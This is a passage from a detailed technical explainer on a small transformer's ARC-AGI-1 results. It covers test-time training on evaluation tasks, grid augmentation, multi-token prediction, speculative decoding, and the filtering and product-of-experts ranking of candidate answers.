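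On Hacker News, a commenter called TZubiri recalled students who did well on exams by working through past papers, and said that training on a benchmark makes a model good at that benchmark instead of generally useful. mvakde, posting as evilmathkid, answered that the model is in effect born during the exam and learns everything there, from a permitted training set and the questions. That analogy fits the time limit. TZubiri's point about usefulness still holds, because a model that has learned only ARC can do only ARC, and Cognizant itself says that such models can't replace general ones.

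The suspicion that these models merely fit the public puzzles is easier to test. ARC Prize ran HRM on the semi-private set, where the model had to learn from the demonstration pairs of tasks its developers had never seen. It scored 32%, compared with 41% on the public set. ARC Prize described the nine-point drop as on the high side of normal, but wrote that a model overfitted to the public tasks could have scored 10% or less. This shows that the training method can carry over to unseen tasks, though it doesn't show that Cognizant's model does so.

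Training on the evaluation tasks also doesn't guarantee a high score. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) trained several small networks under this kind of protocol. An ordinary network without recursion, used as a control, scored 33.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Their best design scored 59.5%, still well short of 76%.

### What ARC Prize's policy says

Critics point to a phrase in ARC Prize's testing policy, "test taker must not know what the test will be". Taken literally, it seems to forbid training on evaluation tasks. mvakde reads "test taker" as the human developer, who must not design a system around puzzles already seen. That reading has some support, because the phrase opens a passage on data security and what follows is about keeping hidden tasks secret. The passage also covers whether a system is learning and adapting, which a system does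 when it updates its weights during the test.

The policy has no rule on test-time training. It allows anyone to use the public tasks for research and development, and doesn't limit the computation used to train a model beforehand. ARC Prize's conduct indicates more clearly that it accepts the practice. It published HRM's results as official verified scores, and in 2025 it gave first prize for papers to the Tiny Recursive Model, which, like HRM, learns from the test tasks' demonstration pairs. In its review of that year, ARC Prize described such methods as doing all their material task-specific training at test time. It presented this as unusual and did not suggest that it broke any rule.

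Under the policy, people who publish their own scores on public data should state clearly which data they tested on, how they tested, and that ARC Prize has not verified the result.

### Eight orientations, new colours and larger cells

Three thousand pairs is very little for a 75-million-parameter network, which could simply memorise them. Cognizant multiplied its examples by recolouring, rotating, reflecting and enlarging the grids. The grid 1 2 / 3 0 is small enough to show every orientation:

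| Rotation or reflection | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 1 2 / 3 0 |
| Quarter turn clockwise | 3 1 / 0 2 |
| Half turn | 0 3 / 2 1 |
| Quarter turn anticlockwise | 2 0 / 1 3 |
| Flip left to right | 2 1 / 0 3 |
| Flip top to bottom | 3 0 / 1 2 |
| Flip across the diagonal from top left | 1 3 / 2 0 |
| Flip across the diagonal from top right | 0 2 / 3 1 |

There are eight transformations because any of the four corners can end up at the top left, and either of the two edges that meet at that corner can become the top row. Mathematicians call these the dihedral transformations of the square. They also work on rectangular grids, although four of them swap height and width.

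Recolouring replaces each colour with another throughout the task. If 1 becomes 4, 2 becomes 7 and 3 becomes 5, the grid becomes 4 7 / 5 0. Developers often leave colour 0 alone because it is usually the background. The other nine colours can be rearranged in 9! ways, or 362,880. If the background can change too, there are 10!, or 3,628,800. For a task with few colours, most of these produce duplicates. A task with three colours besides the background has 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 distinct recolourings, and eight orientations bring the total to 4,032 versions. A task with only one such colour has nine recolourings.

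Training doesn't require every possible recolouring. The first version of mvakde's model used 100 recolourings in each of the eight orientations, or 800 versions per task.

Enlarging turns each cell into a block. At double size, the example becomes

1 1 2 2 / 1 1 2 2 / 3 3 0 0 / 3 3 0 0.

Enlarging the grids offers fewer possibilities, because no grid may exceed 30 cells in either direction. A 10-by-10 grid can double or triple in size, but a 16-by-16 grid can't grow. Enlarging also takes more computation, because doubling a grid's height and width gives it four times as many cells, and the transformer must make about sixteen times as many comparisons between them.

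### When the rule changes with the grid

Some rules survive all of this. "Fill the grid with the colour of the one coloured cell" is the same rule whichever way up the grid is and whatever the colour. The falling rule is different. A quarter turn clockwise sends pair C from the table above to

0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 6 0 → 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 6 0 0,

and the cell now slides to the left. Recolouring can change a rule too: "delete the red cells" becomes "delete the blue cells" if red and blue trade places. Enlarging turns "draw a border one cell wide" into "draw a border two cells wide".

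The altered pairs are still good examples, because they all obey the same new rule. Suppose the original rule is a function *f* that turns each input *x* into an output *y*, and *T* is a rotation, reflection or recolouring. Applying *T* to both grids gives a pair that obeys the rule

$$f' = T f T^{-1},\qquad f'(Tx)=T f(T^{-1}Tx)=T f(x)=Ty$$

The new rule, *f*′, undoes the alteration *T*, applies the old rule *f* and makes the alteration again. If applying *f* and *T* in either order gives the same result, *f*′ is the same as *f*. Otherwise *f*′ is a new rule, which gives the system a new task.

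This works only if every grid in the task is transformed in the same way. If the system rotated pair A but not pair C, the demonstration would show a cell sliding left while the correct answer had a cell falling down, and the model would learn to ignore its demonstration. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck add that the transformation reveals nothing about the hidden answer. The system can rotate a test input without knowing its output.

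Changing a task's rule creates a problem for models that have no demonstration in their context, because a single coloured cell in an empty grid doesn't show whether it should fall down or slide left. To deal with this, HRM gave every altered version of a task its own identification number. mvakde's first model used the same task label for all versions, and a later one added a second label for the orientation, which helped very slightly. For the later model, mvakde also stopped changing colours that appear only in a task's outputs. If the rule is to mark the centre in yellow, for example, and yellow never occurs in the inputs, changing yellow to green in some training examples would give the same input two different correct answers, with no way to tell which applied.

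Cognizant's model can use the demonstration pair, which shows the direction of movement and the colour of the mark, and augmentation strongly encourages it to do so. If the falling task appeared only in its original form, the model could learn that cells like these fall down and ignore the demonstration. When the task also appears with cells moving left, right and up, any fixed rule fails in most versions, so the model needs the demonstration. Cognizant gives a related reason for augmentation, that it forces the model to look past surface details.

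Augmentation brings in some human knowledge. A developer decides that a rotated puzzle is still a valid puzzle, so the network doesn't have to learn this from the original tasks. mvakde uses augmentation but says he hates it and wants to find a way to do without it.

### What the analysis of HRM found

ARC Prize's 2025 study of HRM gives some of the best earlier evidence on how much these choices matter. HRM's developers had attributed its performance to what they described as a brain-inspired design, with a slow planning module and a fast working one. ARC Prize replaced that design with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. Without any tuning, the transformer scored within about five points of HRM. Letting the network revise its answer repeatedly helped much more. One revision added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

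The researchers then removed the 400 training tasks and ConceptARC, so HRM learned only from the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs. It still scored 31%, down from 41%, and ARC Prize concluded that HRM mostly learns solutions to the specific tasks it will be tested on. ARC Prize guessed that training on each task alone would give about 21%, the score of an earlier system that trains that way.

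Augmentation during training was critical. HRM's developers made 1,000 versions of each task, but ARC Prize found that 300 gave nearly the same score and 30 came within 4% of the maximum. Using many versions when answering mattered much less. HRM answers each version of a task separately and submits the two most common results. A model trained on many versions scored only slightly lower when it answered fewer of them.

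The finding about training probably applies to Cognizant's model too, since it also has few original tasks to learn from. The finding about answering is less certain to apply. HRM can answer only the versions of a task it saw in training, so ARC Prize could test fewer versions but not more. Cognizant's system also ranks its answers by probability instead of counting votes, which may make better use of extra versions.

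Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck's results help to explain why a few dozen versions of each task work so well. They compared training on 51 versions of each evaluation task with training on 1,001, keeping the total amount of training constant, so each version was repeated less often when there were more of them. The Tiny Recursive Model did better with 1,001 versions in nine of ten comparisons, but typically by less than a point. The image-based network did better with 1,001 in only three of ten. Increasing the total training about twentyfold helped both networks in every comparison, typically by five or six points. They ran each setting only once, so differences of a point or less may be chance, but the benefit of more training is too consistent to be chance.

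ARC Prize did not determine which kinds of augmentation help most. HRM's results don't show how much enlargement helps, because the augmentations ARC Prize describes for HRM are rotations, flips and colour swaps.

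## Predicting four tokens ahead instead of one

Cognizant's model learns to predict the next four tokens at every position, whereas an ordinary autoregressive transformer learns to predict only the next one. This method is called multi-token prediction. Cognizant reports that the model scored about 76% with it and about 70% with next-token prediction. On 400 tasks, that means roughly 304 solved instead of 280. Both scores are rounded, so the real difference could be anything from about 20 to 28 tasks. This is a net gain, since the four-token version may have missed some tasks that the other version solved.

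### The two training losses

A loss is a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct tokens. Training adjusts the parameters to make it smaller. For next-token prediction the loss is

$$L_1=-\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log p_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

Here *x*₁ to *x*_T are the *T* tokens of a training sequence, *t* is the model's current position, and θ is the set of all the model's parameters. The term *p*_θ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token, given the first *t* tokens. The minus sign turns the logarithm of that probability into a penalty. The penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%. The sum adds up the penalties for the whole sequence.

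Multi-token prediction adds more penalties at each position:

$$L_n=-\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\;\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,\,T-t)}\log p_\theta^{(i)}(x_{t+i}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

The new symbol *n* is the number of tokens to predict, which is four in Cognizant's model. The index *i* counts them, and *p*_θ^(i) is the model's prediction for the token *i* places ahead. The upper limit of the second sum leaves out places beyond the end of the sequence. If *n* is 1, the formula reduces to the first one. All four predictions use the same context, so the model must predict the fourth token without seeing the three before it.

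Developers can also give the longer-range predictions less weight than the next-token prediction. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) found that lowering this weight made a language model better at predicting the next token and worse at predicting the later ones. Cognizant does not say how it weighted the predictions.

### Four heads on one network

A network's output head turns its internal representation of the sequence into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, gave a single network several heads. Most of its layers form a shared trunk, which processes the sequence once. Each head is one more transformer layer that takes the trunk's output and predicts the token a different number of positions ahead. During training, the errors from all the heads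 are used to update the trunk, so it has to learn features that are useful for all the predictions. The model can then generate text with the next-token head alone, in which case any gain in accuracy must come from how the extra predictions changed the trunk during training.

Researchers used multi-token prediction in 2018 to speed up text generation and in 2020 to train a model called ProphetNet. After Gloeckle and colleagues showed in 2024 that it could improve large language models, the Chinese company DeepSeek adopted it for DeepSeek-V3, with heads that work in sequence, each building on the one before. In October 2026, Teoh also listed DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it.

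Extra heads add few parameters when the vocabulary is small. Aynetdinov and Akbik (2025) calculate in *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models* that even a simple head for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens adds 65 million parameters to a 1.3-billion-parameter model, almost as many as Cognizant's whole network has. The same kind of head for 14 tokens would need about 14,000 parameters if the trunk represented each position with 1,000 numbers.

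### Why the gain is surprising in a small model

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes on computer code and tested them on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. The scores are the percentage solved at the first attempt:

| Parameters | Next-token training | Four-token training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 billion | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| 3 billion | 11.1 | 12.7 |
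| 6.7 billion | 23.9 | 26.0 |
| 13 billion | 26.0 | 30.5 |

The method hurt the two smallest models, and even the smallest was four times the size of Cognizant's. Teoh found in 2026 that a model with 167 million parameters also predicted the next token of ordinary text slightly worse after multi-token training. The results from language models alone would suggest that the method lowers Cognizant's score.

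Aynetdinov and Akbik's explanation is that a small network can hold only limited information about upcoming tokens. They compared models that read word fragments with models that read single bytes, which carry less information each. Predicting four fragments ahead made a 1.3-billion-parameter model's next-token predictions about 10% worse, measured by how well it compresses text, while predicting four bytes ahead made them only about 2% worse. A grid colour carries even less information because there are only ten colours, so a small network may have enough capacity to predict four cells ahead.

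Teoh's analysis points to another difference between text and grids. Let *p* be the probabilities that an extra head gives for a distant token, *q* the probabilities that the next-token head gives for the same token once the model has read everything before it, and *x* the correct answer, with 1 for the right token and 0 for all the others. The error that trains the extra head then splits into two parts:

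$$p-x=(p-q)+(q-x)$$

The extra head can reduce the first part by learning to predict early what the model will predict later. The second part is the error that remains even when the model has read everything up to that token. In text, much of this error is noise, because a sentence can continue in many ways and even a perfect model can't know which one the writer chose. Teoh found that the second part made up about 80% of the extra heads' training signal to the trunk, and that its ratio of signal to noise was about four times lower. An ARC output should have much less of this noise, because it has only one correct continuation once the rule is known. But neither Teoh nor Aynetdinov and Akbik tested grids.

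Gloeckle and colleagues trained small models, with 30 million and 100 million parameters, to do polynomial arithmetic, which has exact answers. Switching to multi-token prediction improved accuracy more than tripling the model's size did. That task is probably a better guide to ARC than web text is.

### One row of a grid

Suppose the hidden rule is to double the length of every bar, extending it to the right. The test input contains the row 0 3 3 0 0 0 0 0, so the correct output row is 0 3 3 3 3 0 0 0. During training the model always has the correct earlier cells in view, even if it would have got them wrong itself. This is standard practice and goes by the name of teacher forcing. It allows a shortcut, which is to repeat the latest cell without working out the rule:

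| Cell to predict | Predictions within the row | Correct by repeating the latest cell |
|---|---|---|
| Next | 7 | 5 |
| Two ahead | 6 | 3 |
| Three ahead | 5 | 1 |
| Four ahead | 4 | 0 |

After the first 3, the next cell is also a 3, so the model can predict it by repeating the last cell. The cell four places on is a 0, just past the end of the bar. To predict that 0, the model has to compute that the bar is four cells long, and this length depends on the rule and the input.

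The extra predictions also give the end of the bar more weight in training. Next-token prediction makes only one prediction that crosses from the last 3 to the cells after it, while predicting four ahead makes ten. Four of these are made at the last 3, three at the 3 before it, then two, then one. A step between two cells of the same colour gets only four. Gloeckle and colleagues show that, when a model predicts *n* tokens ahead, a decisive step counts *n*(*n* + 1)/2 times and an unimportant one *n* times. Predicting four ahead therefore gives decisive steps 2.5 times the relative weight.

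The 70% and 76% scores do not confirm this explanation of why the method could help. Gloeckle and colleagues call their account speculation. Cognizant says only that looking ahead encourages outputs that stay coherent for longer.

Predicting four tokens ahead also leaves the model some shortcuts. If all the rows of an output are the same, it can copy the next four cells from the row above. Except in very narrow grids, the cell directly below is more than four tokens away, so the model learns little from the extra predictions about how a column continues. The rotated training examples should help, because they turn columns into rows.

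### What the planning experiments add

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies the same shortcut in a simpler puzzle. Several paths lead out from a starting point, and the model must write out the one that ends at a given target. Only the first step requires a choice, because every later point has one way forward. A model trained to predict the next token learns to follow a path but not to choose the right one. With two paths it scored 50%, the same as guessing. Training it to predict one more token raised the score to 100%, given 500,000 examples. The network had 16 million parameters, so a small model can benefit a great deal.

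The researchers then used a branching tree, where the shortcut of following the path fails because every step requires a choice. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, so it must do more than block that shortcut. The explanation based on one row of a grid may be incomplete too.

Mathematical analysis by Huang and colleagues suggests that predicting several tokens ahead also teaches a model to work backwards from the end of a path. They studied a simplified transformer with two layers that predicts two tokens ahead on paths of three points. The second of those tokens is the target, which is already in the prompt. The error in predicting it trains the first layer directly, and this layer learns to look up the target. The second layer can then find the point that leads there. With next-token prediction, the first layer's training signal has to pass through a second layer that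 has not yet learned anything. They prove that in their setup this pushes the first layer away from looking up the target. They also found similar backward patterns in a standard transformer with eight layers.

Something similar could help on grids. A model that works out where a bar ends before writing it is less likely to make it too long. But an ARC prompt doesn't state where the bar ends, so the model has to infer this from the demonstration, and the proof doesn't cover that inference. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) studies mazes, which look more like ARC tasks, and compares next-token training with an objective that makes the model predict several steps forwards and backwards.

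### Writing several cells per pass

The extra heads can also make generation faster. An autoregressive model normally needs one pass through the network for every token it writes. Cognizant's system uses self-speculative decoding, in which the model drafts several tokens and then checks its own draft. A common form of the method works like this:

1. In one pass, the next-token head writes one token, and the other three heads draft the three tokens after it.
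2. The model reads all three drafted tokens in a single pass. At each place, the next-token head gives the token it would have written there.
3. The system keeps the draft up to the first disagreement. There it uses the next-token head's choice instead and discards the rest of the draft. If there is no disagreement, it keeps all three tokens and adds the next-token head's prediction for the one after them.
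4. The checking pass has also produced three new drafted tokens, so the system goes back to step 2.

The output row from the earlier example has nine tokens, including the new-row mark. Suppose the extra heads at one point draft a bar that is one cell too long:

| Pass | Draft to check | Tokens the system keeps | Written so far | Next draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | 1 | 3, 3, 3 |
| 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5 | 3, 0, 0 |
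| 3 | 3, 0, 0 | 0 | 6 | 0, 0, new row |
| 4 | 0, 0, new row | 0, 0, new row | 9 | Continues in the next row |

The row takes four passes instead of nine. The fourth pass also produces the first token of the next row, which the table leaves out.

The mistake in the third pass wastes time but does not affect the answer. Because each prediction depends only on earlier tokens, the next-token head gives the same result whether the model processes those tokens together or one at a time. The system keeps a drafted token only if this head would have chosen it after the same earlier tokens. After a mismatch, the system discards the later checks because they were based on a wrong token. Apart from tiny rounding differences in the hardware, the finished grid is the same as the one the next-token head would have produced alone.

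That argument assumes that the model always chooses its most probable token. If it instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, a different check is needed. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that the next-token head and the drafting head, respectively, assign to a drafted token. The system keeps the token with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). If it rejects the token, it samples a replacement from the tokens to which the next-token head assigns a higher probability than the drafting head did, in proportion to the difference. Individual outputs may differ from those of ordinary generation, but every possible grid is exactly as likely under both methods.

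Gloeckle and colleagues tested this in a 7-billion-parameter model. With four heads, it generated an average of 3.5 tokens per pass on code and ran about three times as fast. On Wikipedia text, it generated 3.1 tokens per pass and ran 2.7 times as fast. Teoh's 167-million-parameter model, which is closer in size to Cognizant's, ran 1.8 to 1.9 times as fast on various kinds of text. Grids often contain long runs of one colour, so drafts should succeed often and fail mainly at the edges of those runs. Cognizant says the method made generation faster but does not say by how much.

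### What one comparison can't settle

Two otherwise identical training runs with different random starting values would probably score differently. Cognizant's group of eight models outscored a single one by about four points, so the eight evidently do not all solve the same tasks. Similarly, in *arc tiny transformer models*, a published collection of small networks for ARC, one copy of a 50-million-parameter model scored 47.75% after adapting to the evaluation tasks, and three separately adapted copies together scored 51.50%. Neither result shows how much single runs vary. Cognizant would need to train each version several times to measure that, as Huang and colleagues did. Any score on 400 tasks also has a margin of error.

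The two versions may not have had the same resources either. When Teoh added three heads to a model with 1.2 billion parameters, training slowed by about a fifth. Gloeckle and colleagues avoided adding parameters to their multi-token models by removing a layer from the trunk for each added head. If Cognizant simply added heads, the next-token version could have trained for more steps in the same time. The four-token version could also have produced more candidates because it generates faster.

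Four tokens may not be the best distance. In Gloeckle and colleagues' tests with 7-billion-parameter models, four was best on two sets of programming problems, while six was better on a third. Models that read single bytes did best with eight and worse with 16 or 32. Huang and colleagues tried distances up to seven on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must find true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Accuracy was 10% with next-token prediction, 70% with three tokens, 63% with four and 87% with seven. For ARC, Cognizant compares only one-token and four-token prediction.

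The comparison also doesn't show whether multi-token training helped the model write the correct grid for more tasks, or improved the probabilities that the system uses to choose its two answers, so that it more often chose a correct grid the model could already write. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), a paper on another small ARC network, separates these two effects by varying how many answers count toward the score. When many count, the score shows whether the correct grid is among the candidates, but when only one or two count, it also depends on how the candidates are ranked. Cognizant could run this test on both versions, or have each version rank the other's candidates.

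## Generating candidate answers and choosing two

Cognizant's system has the trained model write output grids for several views of each task, then chooses the two it may submit. The system can fail because the model never writes the correct grid, or because the model writes it but the system ranks it too low.

### One task from test input to submission

Take the falling task again. The demonstration pair is 0 3 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 → 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 3 0, and the test input is 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 / 0 0 0. The system transforms the pair and the test input in the same way, has the model write an output, and reverses the transformation. The outputs below are hypothetical:

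| View | Test input in this view | Model's output | Output after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 |
| Quarter turn clockwise | 0 5 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 5 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 |
| Flip left to right, 5 becomes 2 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 2 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 2 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 / 0 0 0 |
| Flip top to bottom | 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 5 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 5 / 0 0 0 |
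| Half turn | 0 0 0 / 0 0 5 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 5 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 |

In the quarter-turn view, where falling becomes sliding left, the model moves the 5 to the left edge. Turning the grid back puts the 5 at the bottom. The result is identical to the output from the original view, so the system merges the two, leaving four candidates.

The half-turn view produced a grid with an extra row. Every demonstration output is the same size as its input, so a size check removes this candidate. Of the three that pass, one is correct and the other two come from mistaking the rule for a flip or a half turn. The system has to rank these three to decide which one to leave out.

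If an enlarged view doubles the width and height of every cell, the model should write its output in 2-by-2 blocks of a single colour. If a block contains more than one colour, the output can't be reduced to the original scale, so the system must discard or repair it. Cognizant trained the model on enlarged grids but gives only a general description of the transformations used for answering.

The system's description also does not specify how many views it uses or whether the model writes more than one grid per view. The ARChitects, whose 2024 entry worked in a similar way, used 16 views and let the model write several grids for each. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) reports that each of the eight orientations appeared twice, with random colours and a random order of demonstrations. In each view, a search extended partial grids one token at a time and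 abandoned any whose probability fell below 9%. The probabilities of all possible grids add up to 1, so no view could produce more than eleven candidates.

After merging, this search left an average of 9.3 candidates per task, and these included the correct grid for 76.0% of the public evaluation tasks. When the model wrote only one grid per view, always choosing the most probable next token, there were 6.7 candidates per task, and these included the correct grid for 70.8% of the tasks.

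### What the symbolic checks remove

Cognizant's checks enforce, among other relationships, a constant ratio between input and output size. Suppose every demonstration turns a 3-by-3 grid into a 9-by-9 one, and the test input is also 3 by 3. A 6-by-6 candidate is twice as wide as its input instead of three times as wide, so the system can remove it without running the model again.

Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, describe a fuller set of checks for a 200-million-parameter transformer:

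- If all the demonstration outputs have the same size, the candidate must have that size too. If they are all the same multiple of their inputs' size, the candidate must be that multiple of the test input's size.
- The candidate may contain only colours that appear in the demonstrations or the test input.
- If every demonstration output is a part of its input, the candidate must be a part of the test input. If every input is a part of its output, the candidate must contain the test input. Both versions allow for rotations and reflections.

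A colour check that looked only at the demonstrations would remove the correct answer in the miniature task that fills a grid with one colour. That answer consists entirely of 8s, and 8 appears in the test input but not in the demonstrations.

A check can also go wrong when the demonstrations share a relationship by coincidence. Suppose the rule replaces every coloured cell with a copy of the whole grid, and every empty cell with an empty block of the same size. A 3-by-3 input gives a 9-by-9 output. If all the demonstration inputs are 3 by 3 but the test input is 4 by 4, the correct output is 16 by 16. A check for constant output size would require 9 by 9, and a check for a constant ratio of output to input size would require 12 by 12, so either would remove the correct answer.

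Such mistakes seem to be rare. Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues tested their system on 177 tasks they had designed. The checks removed 35 to 55% of the candidates, but the share of tasks with the correct grid among the candidates fell only from 69.1% to 68.1%. Without the checks, the final score was 32.0% instead of 46.1%, averaged over five runs.

A difference of 14 points is large for a few simple rules. This may be partly because their system discards the least frequent half of the candidates before its final ranking, so common but invalid grids could push out the correct one. The benefit also depends on how often a model produces invalid grids. Cognizant's model may produce fewer, in which case its checks would contribute less.

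### Adding up support across views

The remaining candidates go back to the model for what Cognizant calls augmented likelihood scoring. Its description matches the method that Franzen and colleagues developed for ARC and call a product of experts, a technique they trace to papers by Geoffrey Hinton from 1999 and 2002. As a formula, it is

$$S(s)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p_\theta\big(\phi_j(s)\mid \phi_j(c)\big)$$

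Here *s* is the candidate grid, *c* is the demonstration pair and the test input, and φ_j is the transformation that produces view *j* out of *m* views. For each view, the system applies φ_j to both the puzzle and the candidate, then computes the probability that the model would generate the transformed candidate. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities ranks the candidates in the same order as multiplying the probabilities would, but avoids numbers so small that a computer would round them to zero.

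Scoring a grid takes less computation than generating it, because the model can process a finished grid in a single pass. Scoring ten candidates in eight views takes 80 passes. In a run by Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues, scoring took a third as long as generating the candidates.

The views could also use different demonstration pairs, which would help a model that has only one pair in its sequence at a time. In the falling task, the other two pairs rule out the flip and the half turn, so only the correct grid should score well with every pair. Franzen and colleagues did not need to vary the pair, because their model takes all the pairs as input at once. Cognizant mentions only transformed grids, so it is unclear whether its system varies the pair.

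### Why a product can beat a vote

Many ARC systems, including HRM, use voting instead, with one vote per view. Voting ignores how probable the other grids were, which can change the result:

| Candidate | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Votes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.0003 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.027 |

A wins the vote two to one. B's product is 90 times larger, because the model gives A a probability near zero in the third view. The sums of the logarithms are about −8.1 for A and −3.6 for B. The system is allowed two submissions, so it could submit both grids here. The choice of method affects the score only when it determines whether the correct grid is in the top two.

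Franzen and colleagues compared four ways of combining the probabilities, using the same candidates each time:

| Ranking by | Preferred in the example | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability in any view | A | 63.5% |
| Sum of the probabilities | A | 66.6% |
| Lowest probability in any view | B | 68.8% |
| Product of the probabilities | B | 71.6% |

The two methods that penalise a grid for scoring badly in one view did better than the two that don't. Franzen and colleagues did not include voting in this comparison, but Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues tested a similar method. They scored 41.7% when they ranked candidates by how often they appeared among about 180 outputs per task, and 46.1% when the final ranking used summed log-probabilities over the eight orientations.

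A model's probabilities differ between views partly because an autoregressive model must commit to early cells before writing later ones. Franzen and colleagues explain that the first cell may depend on the solution to the whole puzzle. If the model gets that cell wrong, it continues from the mistake and can give the rest of the wrong grid a high probability. In a rotated view, the model reaches the cells in a different order, so the same wrong grid may get a much lower probability.

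This can't be the only benefit, though. For their 2025 entry, the ARChitects switched to a model that fills in masked cells over several rounds instead of writing them in order. According to ARC Prize, they still scored candidates from several perspectives.

There is also a mathematical argument for the product. Let *P* be the true probabilities of the possible grids and *P*_j the model's probabilities in view *j*. The combined probabilities are

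$$\bar P(s)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_{j=1}^{m}P_j(s)^{1/m}$$

where *Z* is the number that makes them add up to 1. If *D* measures how far one set of probabilities is from another (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), then

$$D(P\,\|\,\bar P)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}D(P\,\|\,P_j)+\log Z$$

*Z* is never greater than 1, so its logarithm is zero or negative. The combined error is therefore never larger than the average error of the separate views, and it is smaller whenever the views disagree.

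Suppose there are only two possible grids, and the model assigns the correct one a probability of 90% in one view and 50% in another. The combined probability is 75%. The error is 0.29, compared with an average of 0.40 for the separate views. The first view alone would have a lower error, but the system can't identify the best view. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the correct grid will rank first.

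### When scoring across views fails

Because the probabilities from all the views are multiplied, a very low probability from one view can eliminate a candidate. This happens to candidate A in the table of votes, and it would happen even if A were correct. The method therefore works only if the model can handle all the views reasonably well.

Talley, Adekunle and colleagues (2026) report a failure of this kind in *Multi-Perspective Transformers in ARC-AGI-2 Challenge*. When they tried to combine row-by-row and column-by-column versions of each puzzle in a 20-million-parameter transformer trained mostly on rows, its score on the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set fell from 21.7% to zero. The model produced no valid grids, so the experiment shows that unfamiliar views can break a system but provides little evidence about ranking itself.

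Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues provide clearer evidence that varied training helps with ranking. They normally train their model on grids read both row by row and in a zigzag, with every other row reversed. When they left out the zigzag versions, the correct grid was among the candidates almost as often (68.3% of tasks instead of 69.1%), but the final score fell from 46.1% to 40.0%. Cognizant's model was trained on transformed grids, so views made with the same kinds of transformations should resemble its training data.

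Even with familiar views, the method can't correct a mistake that the model makes in all of them. If the model has learned to flip the grid in the falling task, the flipped grid will score well in every orientation. The same model generates and scores the candidates, so an error in the rule it has learned affects both steps.

Scoring can work well when the rules are always the same, as in Sudoku. Franzen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 128,000 Sudoku puzzles and tested it on 1,000 new ones. It solved 53%, and whenever the correct solution was among its candidates, that solution had the highest product. But in ARC, the model has to judge answers by a rule it may have inferred incorrectly.

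### Missing grids and misranked grids

Several research groups have measured how often the correct grid is among the candidates and how often it reaches the top two. The table gives their results as percentages of tasks. All the results are for the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set except those of Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues, who used their own 177 tasks. *TraceViT* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an 18-million-parameter network of the same name that treats puzzles as images and votes over 510 views. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* reports the figures for the Tiny Recursive Model, which votes over about 880 views.

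| System | In the top two | Written but ranked lower | Never written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franzen and colleagues, 9% threshold | 71.6 | 4.4 | 24.0 |
| Franzen and colleagues, 0.5% threshold | 71.8 | 11.7 | 16.5 |
| TraceViT | 67.8 | 8.5 | 23.8 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 43.9 | 21.6 | 34.5 |
| Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues | 46.1 | 23.0 | 30.9 |

In every case, the system failed more often because the correct grid was missing from its candidates than because it ranked that grid too low. Liu and colleagues conclude that better ranking could add at most 8.5 points to TraceViT's score, and that further progress has to come from the model that writes the grids. Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues call selection their main bottleneck, although their own figures show more tasks with no correct candidate. Their system loses far more to ranking than TraceViT does. According to *Structured Sparse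 Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*, CHARM scores ten points higher with 1,000 guesses than with two, so it also loses a good deal to ranking.

Whether the system fails to generate the correct grid or generates it but fails to choose it depends on how extensively it searches. A transformer gives every possible grid some probability, however small, so a long enough search would produce the correct one. When Franzen and colleagues lowered their threshold from 9% to 0.5%, they found the correct grid for another 7.5% of tasks but solved only 0.2% more. The average number of candidates rose from 9 to 85, and generating them took more than eight times as long.

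Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues found a similar pattern when they switched from one grid per view to ten. The share of tasks with a correct candidate rose by 20 points, but the score rose by only three. Most of the extra candidates are wrong, and the model assigns a low probability to correct grids that only a deep search finds, so they tend to rank low.

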